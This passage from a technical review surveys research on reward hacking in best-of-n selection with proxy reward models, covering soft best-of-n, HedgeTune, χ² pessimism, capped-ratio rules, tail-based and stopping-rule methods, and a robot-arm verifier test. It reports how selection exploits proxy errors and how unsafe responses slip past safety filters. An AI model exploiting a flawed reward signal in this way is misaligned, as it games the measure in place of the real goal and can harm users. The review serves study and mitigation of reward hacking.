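Soft best-of-n has no simple density, so HedgeTune simulates many pools of n candidates. It computes the covariance between percentile and true reward in each pool under the selection probabilities, then searches for the λ that makes the average covariance zero. Khalaf and colleagues found this version much harder to solve, and it was numerically unstable when they used standard density estimates.

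The derivative can be zero at a low point as well as at a peak. In the example with two turning points, a root-finder could return n = 4, or even n = 26, which is the worst choice above n = 1. It seems safer to compute the expected true reward for every candidate n and look at the whole curve. This takes almost no extra computation because the same scores can be used for every n.

The calibration data must also include enough responses from the top percentiles. Best-of-n at n = 100 depends mostly on the top few percent of responses, and a set of 100 responses per prompt contains about one from the top 1%.

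### Tests on language models

In the synthetic test with reversed top scores, Khalaf and colleagues used summaries that a small open language model (Pythia, 1.4 billion parameters) wrote of one Reddit post, and they varied the reversed share from 5% to 20%. With only the top 5% reversed, soft best-of-n with the best λ gained about 10% over best-of-n at the same n. We can't tell from this how soft best-of-n compares with best-of-n at its own best n. The reported "true reward" is also an unusual measure, the probability that the selected summary's true reward exceeds a random summary's by at least 10%.

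A second test used proxies whose errors arose from training. Its gold model was AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences. The dataset had 12,600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, all from a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. Khalaf and colleagues trained 44-million-parameter proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 pairs labelled by AlpacaRM, with four random seeds per setting. In half the settings, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators.

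Reward hacking appeared even with clean labels, but it was more pronounced with noisy labels and with less training data. Where it occurred, soft best-of-n with a suitable λ reached the same peak true reward as the other two rules and then stayed almost flat as n grew. Hedging therefore made large n safe but did not improve on the best fixed n, which agrees with the u − u¹⁰⁰ example. With some proxies, the true reward fell from the start, and the best policy was to ignore the proxy (n = 1 or λ = 0). In a few runs, the true reward was flat or falling at small and medium n and then suddenly rose, which Khalaf and colleagues did not explain.

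These proxies are tiny, and Khalaf and colleagues seem to have chosen the best settings using the same gold scores they report. The test therefore shows that a good setting exists, but is weaker evidence that a small calibration set would find it.

The version presented at the NeurIPS conference adds tests in mathematics and reasoning. Khalaf and colleagues report that hedging reduced reward hacking on MMLU Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, with reward models of up to 8 billion parameters. These tests are valuable because the reward models are up to about 180 times the size of the 44-million-parameter proxies, and because the true reward is whether the answer is correct, so the result doesn't depend on a gold model's biases.

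### Choosing n with one true reward per prompt

Khalaf and colleagues argue that a proxy is still useful when the true reward can be measured, because the judge that measures it may be too slow or expensive to run on every request. HedgeTune needs the true reward only for calibration, which happens once. However, it needs a true reward for every sampled response in the calibration set, and it doesn't indicate how uncertain its answer is.

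*Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems. Its method estimates the value of best-of-n for each candidate n from logged data with only one response and one true reward per prompt. A company might already have such data, for instance from user feedback on a deployed assistant.

The estimate has two parts:

- A fitted model predicts the true reward of any response. For each prompt, the method draws a pool of extra, unlabelled responses from the base model and averages the predicted reward of the top-scoring response over all subsets of size n. A counting formula gives this average without listing the subsets.
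- The logged responses correct the fitted model's errors. The method takes the difference between the observed and predicted true reward and weights it by how much likelier best-of-n is to return that response than the base model is.

Computing that weight normally requires the probability of the response, which many commercial models don't reveal. But for best-of-n, the weight depends only on the response's rank. When repeated responses are rare, it is approximately n·u^(n−1), where u is the proxy percentile, and the same unlabelled pool is enough to estimate it for every n. Schweisthal and colleagues prove that their confidence intervals remain valid in large samples even if the fitted reward model is wrong.

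The weights also make large n hard to evaluate. At n = 100, a response at the 99th percentile has a weight of 37, while one at the 90th has a weight of 0.003, so almost all the information comes from the few logged responses that scored near the top. By a standard rule of thumb, 1,000 logged responses are worth about 190 equally weighted ones at n = 10 and only about 20 at n = 100. A good fitted model reduces the noise, but choosing the n with the highest estimate could still select one whose estimate is too high by chance, which would be another winner's curse.

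Schweisthal and colleagues therefore offer a cautious rule called Safe Improvement. For each n, it computes a lower confidence bound on the improvement over the base model, then picks the n with the highest bound. If no bound is above zero, it uses n = 1. The bounds hold jointly for all candidate values of n, so searching among them doesn't invalidate the guarantee. With enough data, best-of-n with the chosen n is unlikely to do worse than the base model on average, although it can still do worse on individual prompts.

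They tested the method on synthetic data and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and report that its estimates were accurate and its choices of n effective. They also used 512 stored responses to each of 1,319 test problems to measure how the accuracy of best-of-n changed with n, with an OASST reward model as the proxy. For three base models, the proxy reward kept rising with n while accuracy peaked and then fell, so they could not have found the best n from the proxy reward alone.

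The method still needs some true rewards from prompts like those the system will face, and it picks one n for all prompts. But it needs only one label per prompt, much less than HedgeTune requires, and falling back to n = 1 seems like the right default when there is little evidence that selection helps.

### A test in robot control

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested soft best-of-n on a model that controls a simulated robot arm. The model proposes short sequences of actions based on camera images and an instruction. A verifier simulates each sequence five steps ahead and scores it for safety and progress. The robot carries out the selected sequence, and the process repeats. Khattar and colleagues introduced three kinds of error into the verifier: random errors of about 10 cm in predicted object positions, an arm that responds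 too weakly to commands, and one that responds too strongly.

Across 60 cases with ten attempts each, the base model completed 43.8% of tasks safely. Best-of-n with n = 75 raised this to 47.0% on average across the three verifier errors, and to 49.8% with an error-free verifier. A faulty verifier therefore helped overall, but some tasks showed clear reward hacking. In a task where the robot hands over a can of soda, safe completion fell from 50% at n = 5 to 10% at n = 75.

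The next table compares best-of-n with soft best-of-n at n = 75, using the λ that Khattar and colleagues highlight for each error. They divide each score by the scores' typical spread before multiplying by λ.

| Verifier error | λ | Safe completion, best-of-n → soft | Safety violations, best-of-n → soft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 16 | 48.7% → 53.0% | 7.8% → 5.2% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 8 | 47.8% → 52.2% | 9.5% → 7.2% |
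| Noisy object positions | 2 | 44.5% → 45.8% | 9.8% → 8.2% |

These gains are modest. If the 600 attempts per setting were independent, the difference between two completion rates near 50% would have a standard error of almost 3 percentage points, so even the largest gain is about 1.5 standard errors. Khattar and colleagues also tried four values of λ on the same tasks they used for their reported results, which somewhat favours soft selection. No single λ was best for both measures under every error, and at λ = 0.5 most of the benefit of selection disappeared.

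Oddly, soft selection with two of the faulty verifiers did better than best-of-n with the error-free one. This could be chance. But the error-free verifier checks only five steps ahead, so its score is still an imperfect proxy for finishing the whole task safely, and hedging could help with that verifier too.

Khattar and colleagues also looked at why a larger n led to unsafe actions. They reused saved decisions with noisy object positions and considered only candidates that the verifier predicted to be safe. The selected action still broke a safety rule in 95 decisions at n = 5 and in 161 at n = 75. Soft selection can make such an action less likely, but it cannot identify which candidates the verifier has wrongly predicted to be safe.

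Finally, they tried refitting the relative weights of safety and progress in the score. On the hardest tasks near people, with an arm that responds too strongly, soft best-of-n at n = 75 completed 34 of 50 attempts safely with the original weights and 43 of 50 with the new ones. The improvement didn't generalize to 57 held-out cases, where safe completion rose only from 52.3% to 53.9% when the arm responded too strongly. When it responded too weakly, the new weights lowered safe completion and increased violations.

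## Limiting deviation however many samples are drawn

In best-of-n, n controls both how widely the system searches and how strongly it favors responses with high proxy reward. With n samples, selection can make an overrated response up to n times as likely as it is under the base model. Several newer rules control the strength of selection separately, so a developer can increase n without selecting more aggressively.

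### Inference-Time Pessimism

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proposed Inference-Time Pessimism, which penalizes deviation from the base model with the χ² divergence instead of the KL divergence. Let π(y) be the probability that the base model writes y, and p(y) the probability that the method returns it. The χ² divergence is half the average of (p(y)/π(y) − 1)² over the base model's responses. It grows with the square of the ratio p/π, so it penalizes large increases in a response's probability much more than the KL divergence does.

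The rule maximizes the average proxy reward minus β times this divergence. The solution is

p(y) = π(y) × relu((R(y) − λ(x))/β)

where R(y) is the proxy reward and relu turns negative numbers into zero. Here λ(x) is a cutoff for the prompt x, chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. It is unrelated to the λ that sets the sharpness of soft best-of-n. The rule never returns a response that scores below the cutoff, and above it the weight rises in a straight line. Soft best-of-n's weights rise exponentially.

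In practice, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw and score n responses.
2. Find the cutoff at which the weights relu((R(y) − λ(x))/β) average 1 over the sample.
3. Go through the responses in turn, accept each with a probability proportional to its weight, and return the first one accepted. If none passes, return one more draw from the base model.

The four candidates in the MBR-BoN example had proxy rewards of 0.60 (A), 0.70 (B), 0.55 (C) and 0.90 (D). With β = 0.1, the cutoff is 0.60 and the weights are 0, 1, 0 and 3, so the rule's target distribution makes D three times as likely as B. With β = 0.05, only D has a positive weight, and with β = 0.5, all four do. Like soft best-of-n, the rule does not account for how unusual D is.

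### Why more samples stop doing harm

The guarantee depends on a quantity C, the average of p(y)/π(y) over the responses the rule returns. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the proxy's average error on returned responses is at most √(C × ε²), where ε² is its mean squared error on the base model's responses. For best-of-n without ties, C is n²/(2n − 1), or about n/2, so the possible error keeps growing with n. For Inference-Time Pessimism with scores between 0 and 1, C is at most 1 + 1/β for any n.

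Huang and colleagues use this to derive a lower limit on the expected true reward that holds for every sufficiently large n. They call this property scaling-monotonic, although performance can still fall somewhat as n grows if it starts above the limit. The number of samples needed is roughly proportional to 1/β, whereas simulating the KL-regularized distribution in the same way can take a number that grows exponentially in 1/β.

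Even with the best n, best-of-n's shortfall from a good comparison policy can be proportional to ε^(2/3). Inference-Time Pessimism with the best β guarantees a shortfall proportional to ε, which no method can improve on in general. If ε is 0.001, those factors are 0.01 and 0.001. However, the best β depends on ε and on how well the base model covers good responses, and a developer usually knows neither.

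### Results at n = 8,192

Huang and colleagues generated about 20,000 responses per prompt and compared best-of-n at n = 8,192 with Inference-Time Pessimism at its best β. The table gives the change in accuracy relative to the base model, Mistral-7B, in percent. The reward models are listed from smallest to largest. MATH is a set of competition problems that are much harder than those in GSM8K.

| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-n | GSM8K, pessimism | MATH, best-of-n | MATH, pessimism |
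|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | −12.1 | +4.2 | −20.1 | +10.3 |
| Gemma-RM | +22.5 | +25.4 | +47.5 | +46.2 |
| Llama-RM | +58.3 | +57.3 | +133.1 | +129.6 |
| ArmoRM | +63.7 | +53.2 | +102.1 | +91.4 |

Pessimism prevented the damage from OASST but lost some of the benefit of ArmoRM. The same pattern appears across the 44 combinations of base model, reward model and task. Pessimism had the higher average in 20 of the 22 combinations with the two smaller reward models, but in only 8 of the 22 with the two larger ones. Many of the differences are within the margin of error.

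The comparison also favours pessimism, because it uses the best β but a fixed and very large n. Huang and colleagues report that best-of-n with a well-chosen n performs about as well. Pessimism's main practical benefit is therefore protection against choosing n too large.

A limit on deviation also can't remove errors already in the pool. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, study systems that discard responses a safety model rejects and apply best-of-n to the rest. Suppose 1% of the base model's responses are unsafe, pass the filter and outscore every safe response. Best-of-n then returns an unsafe response 63% of the time at n = 100 and 99% of the time at n = 500.

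With χ² regularization, the risk has an upper bound that doesn't depend on n. If a share s of the responses that pass the filter are unsafe, the share of returned responses that are unsafe is at most s + √((C − 1)s(1 − s)). For s = 1% and C = 5, this bound is 21%, far above 1%. Wachi and colleagues also note that for some proxies, regularized selection is no safer than best-of-n.

### The case for well-tuned best-of-n

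Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach a more favourable conclusion about best-of-n. Block also co-wrote the Inference-Time Pessimism paper. Their analysis measures performance by win rate against the base model, because people usually compare responses rather than assign them numerical rewards. It measures the proxy's error by how often the proxy and the true reward disagree about which of two base-model responses is better.

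Under these measures, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to constant and logarithmic factors. No other rule that only samples and scores responses can guarantee a substantially better win rate. But best-of-n still suffers from reward hacking when n is too large, so Sriraman and Block propose a variant that maximizes

average proxy reward − R_max × E_M

where R_max is the largest possible reward and E_M is the average of max(p(y)/π(y) − M, 0) over the base model's responses. M caps how many times likelier selection can make any response. Staying below the cap costs nothing, and the penalty for exceeding it is large enough that doing so never pays.

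The solution is to sample from the base model's responses whose scores are in the top 1/M. To approximate this, the system draws n responses and picks one at random from the ⌈n/M⌉ with the highest scores. With n = 1,000 and M = 10, it picks from the top 100. If n is at most M, this is the same as best-of-n.

The next table applies four rules to the earlier artificial example, in which a response at proxy percentile u has true reward u − u¹⁰⁰. The percentile serves as the proxy reward, and every rule except best-of-n selects from a very large pool. Under each setting, no response's probability increases by more than about a factor of ten.

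| Rule | Eligible responses | Average proxy percentile | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft best-of-n, λ = 10 | All, with exponential weights | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Best-of-n, n = 10 | All | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Inference-Time Pessimism, β = 0.02 | Top 20%, with linear weights | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| E_M-regularized, M = 10 | Top 10%, with equal weights | 0.95 | 0.85 |

The E_M rule does best here because it doesn't favour the very top of its range, where the proxy is wrong. At its best setting, M ≈ 7, it achieves 0.86, while best-of-n can't exceed 0.82. This small gap is compatible with the result that best-of-n is "optimal", since that result ignores constant factors.

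M still needs tuning, because too large a value allows reward hacking and too small a value makes too little use of a good proxy. The developer therefore needs some evidence about the true reward, as with HedgeTune. Once M is fixed, drawing more samples only brings the output's distribution closer to the intended one. Sriraman and Block expect best-of-n to remain the dominant method where a decline at large n isn't a concern. Their paper is theoretical and doesn't test the rule on language models.

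They also prove that for any factor, however large, there is a problem where the χ² rule's shortfall in win rate, even with the best β, is at least that many times the E_M rule's. The result concerns specially constructed cases. Such cases probably exist because χ² weights depend on the numerical scores, while win rate depends only on their order. For example, if a few responses score near 1 and all others score between 0 and 0.01, the χ² rule gives the others nearly equal weights unless β is tiny.

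### How both results can hold

The two analyses are compatible because they define success and error differently. Suppose two rare responses are each better than 99% of the base model's output, but one has a true reward of 1 and the other a true reward of 100. Replacing one with the other hardly affects the win rate but greatly changes the expected reward. The examples that Huang and colleagues use to show that best-of-n is suboptimal depend on such rare, valuable responses.

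The pairwise error can also be small when the squared error is large, and vice versa. Doubling every proxy reward can make the squared error very large without changing the pairwise error or which response best-of-n picks. Tiny random errors among nearly equal responses can scramble their order while producing almost no squared error. Sriraman and Block prove that a small pairwise error doesn't guarantee a small loss of expected reward.

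When the true reward is either correct or incorrect, expected reward and win rate are equivalent, and both papers find that well-tuned best-of-n is near-optimal. This fits the experiments above, which used questions with checkable answers. For open-ended tasks, win rate seems reasonable for comparing the general quality of chat responses, but expected reward seems better when an occasional response could do serious harm.

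### When caution costs quality

The results with ArmoRM suggest that caution can forgo some of the benefit of a good proxy. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) try to adjust caution for each prompt, using only the distribution of that prompt's proxy rewards.

They first scale the scores to lie between 0 and 1, then model the probability that a response scores within a distance d of the maximum as d^(1/κ). They call the tail heavy when κ is large, meaning that many responses score near the maximum. With κ = 2, about 32% of responses score above 0.9, compared with only 1% for the "lighter" κ = 0.5. "Heavy tail" usually refers to rare values far beyond the rest, which can't occur here because no score can exceed 1.

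The argument is that when many responses already score near the maximum, sharper selection gains little proxy reward, so the risk of error matters more. When high scores are rare, the system has to select sharply to benefit from them. Best-of-Tails estimates κ from the top √n scores with the Hill estimator, a standard tool for measuring tails. It then gives each response the weight

[1 + (α − 1)λR(y)]^(1/(α−1)), with α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀)

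where λ is the sharpness, as in soft best-of-n, and κ₀ is a typical value of κ, such as the median over prompts. As α approaches 1, the weight becomes soft best-of-n's exp(λR(y)). At α = 2 it is linear in the score, which Hsu and colleagues identify with χ² regularization.

Experiments compared Best-of-Tails with best-of-n, soft best-of-n and a fixed χ² rule for n up to 1,024, using three base models and four reward models on mathematics and multiple-choice questions. As n grew, the true reward under best-of-n and soft best-of-n often rose and then fell, while under the χ² rule it levelled off early. Best-of-Tails reached higher peaks than the χ² rule and avoided the decline. It showed the same advantage on AlpacaFarm, with a reward model as the judge.

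But the comparison may be unfair to χ² regularization. Hsu and colleagues' χ² baseline weights each sample in proportion to its score and omits the cutoff λ(x). If scores are uniform between 0 and 1, these weights select no more sharply than best-of-n with n = 2. The original rule can select as sharply as the developer wants if β is small enough. The early levelling-off may therefore come from the missing cutoff.

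Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that the Hill estimate can be noisy below about 50 samples and misleading when the scores form several clusters, and that the formula for α is a heuristic. A more basic limitation is that we can't tell from the scores alone whether the top responses are as good as their scores suggest, because an accurate proxy and a badly flawed one can produce the same distribution.

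### Warning signs in the tail

Two studies from October 2026 look for signs that a larger n will do harm. Yano and colleagues, whose contest between correct and incorrect responses explained how best-of-n can decline, turn that theory into a stopping rule that needs no correctness labels:

1. After each new sample, fit a mixture of two normal distributions to the scores so far.
2. Assume that the component with the higher mean contains the correct responses.
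3. If the other component has the larger spread, estimate the crossover n* from the fitted means and spreads.
4. Stop once the number of samples reaches n*, but never before 32, and return the highest-scoring response so far.

They report detailed results for RAMO, a reward model with which reward hacking was especially common. The rule was more accurate than plain best-of-n and used far fewer samples where hacking occurred, but it was no more accurate where accuracy kept rising with n.

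The rule has no way to check its assumption in step 2, so if incorrect responses score higher on average, it treats them as the correct ones. It can also fail when the scores don't form two roughly normal groups. Because it never stops before 32 samples, it can't prevent hacking that starts earlier, as in the example where the crossover was near n = 7.

In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) use correctness labels instead. Their statistic is the average true reward of the top-scoring responses minus the average over all responses. A negative value means the responses the proxy scores highest are worse, on average, than a random one. They also prove that the true reward under best-of-n can't have more turning points as n grows than the true reward has as the proxy percentile rises. This generalizes the corrected single-peak result.

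They tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 responses per prompt. The statistic was negative in 6 of the 65 model-task combinations, all on a programming benchmark. One of the six involved Eurus-RM-7B, the gold model in the MBR-BoN experiments. With this model, accuracy on the benchmark peaked at n = 2 and had fallen by 5.9 percentage points at n = 32. With three other reward models, including one with 340 billion parameters, any selection lowered accuracy.

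Gui and colleagues then chose a limit on n using half the data and tested it on the other half. Their statistic predicted where such a limit helps with an AUC of 0.983, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ordinary ranking accuracy scored 0.972, which is not significantly lower, so the new statistic may add little as a predictor. A measure based only on the spread of the top scores got 0.355, which is below chance. This is a reason to doubt that the shape of the scores alone can show when caution is needed, although it wasn't a test of the Hill estimate in Best-of-Tails.

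On the six problem cases, limiting n raised accuracy by 9.2 points over n = 32, the same gain as a rank-based version of soft best-of-n. Over all 65 combinations, the gain was only 0.85 points. Like HedgeTune, the statistic can't detect problems too rare to appear in the labelled pool. With 32 responses per prompt, it provides almost no information about a flaw confined to the top 0.1%.

### Lowering the score of unfamiliar responses

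Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, argue that χ² regularization is too conservative because it restricts unusual responses whether or not the proxy is likely to misjudge them. Their method, called caution, leaves the distribution unconstrained and lowers individual scores. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical responses from the base model. On unfamiliar responses the network makes larger errors, so the rule returns the response with the highest value of

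R(y) − β × prediction error

after standardizing both terms. Training requires prompts and sampled responses but no correctness labels. MBR-BoN also penalizes unusual responses, but it compares each one with the other samples for the same prompt.

Yu and colleagues tested caution with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the base model and OASST as the proxy. They trained the network only on GSM8K problems, so the other two datasets test whether it generalizes. Each cell gives the peak accuracy over all n, then the accuracy at n = 512, in percent.

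| Dataset | Best-of-n | Proxy with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 → 71.5 | 82.6 → 81.1 | 81.3 → 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 13.6 → 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3 → 1.7 | 18.5 → 11.0 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

On GSM8K, caution removed most of the decline and beat best-of-n at its best n, which Inference-Time Pessimism rarely does. On the other two datasets, ignoring the proxy worked better than combining it with the penalty, so OASST apparently made the results worse there. The main comparison doesn't include χ² regularization, so it doesn't show directly which method is better.

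The penalty's strength affected accuracy in a separate test on GSM8K, where Yu and colleagues varied the penalty's share of the combined score. At n = 512, accuracy was 72.5% with a share of 0.2 and 81.0% with a share of 0.8. Predicting a random network's features instead of the reward model's worked much worse, with accuracy of at most 74.9%, which suggests that the reward model's features are important.

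Some of the gain may come from formatting. In one example, the proxy ranked a long, incorrect answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. That answer also lacked the required final line, which may be why it looked unfamiliar. A penalty that detects bad formatting would help on these benchmarks but might do little against a fluent, well-formatted error.

Caution also lacks the protection at large n that Inference-Time Pessimism and the E_M rule provide. It still returns the response with the highest adjusted score, so with enough samples it can select one that the proxy scores too highly and the network scores as familiar. Yu and colleagues prove that caution improves on best-of-n as n grows, but only in a simplified linear model with strong assumptions.
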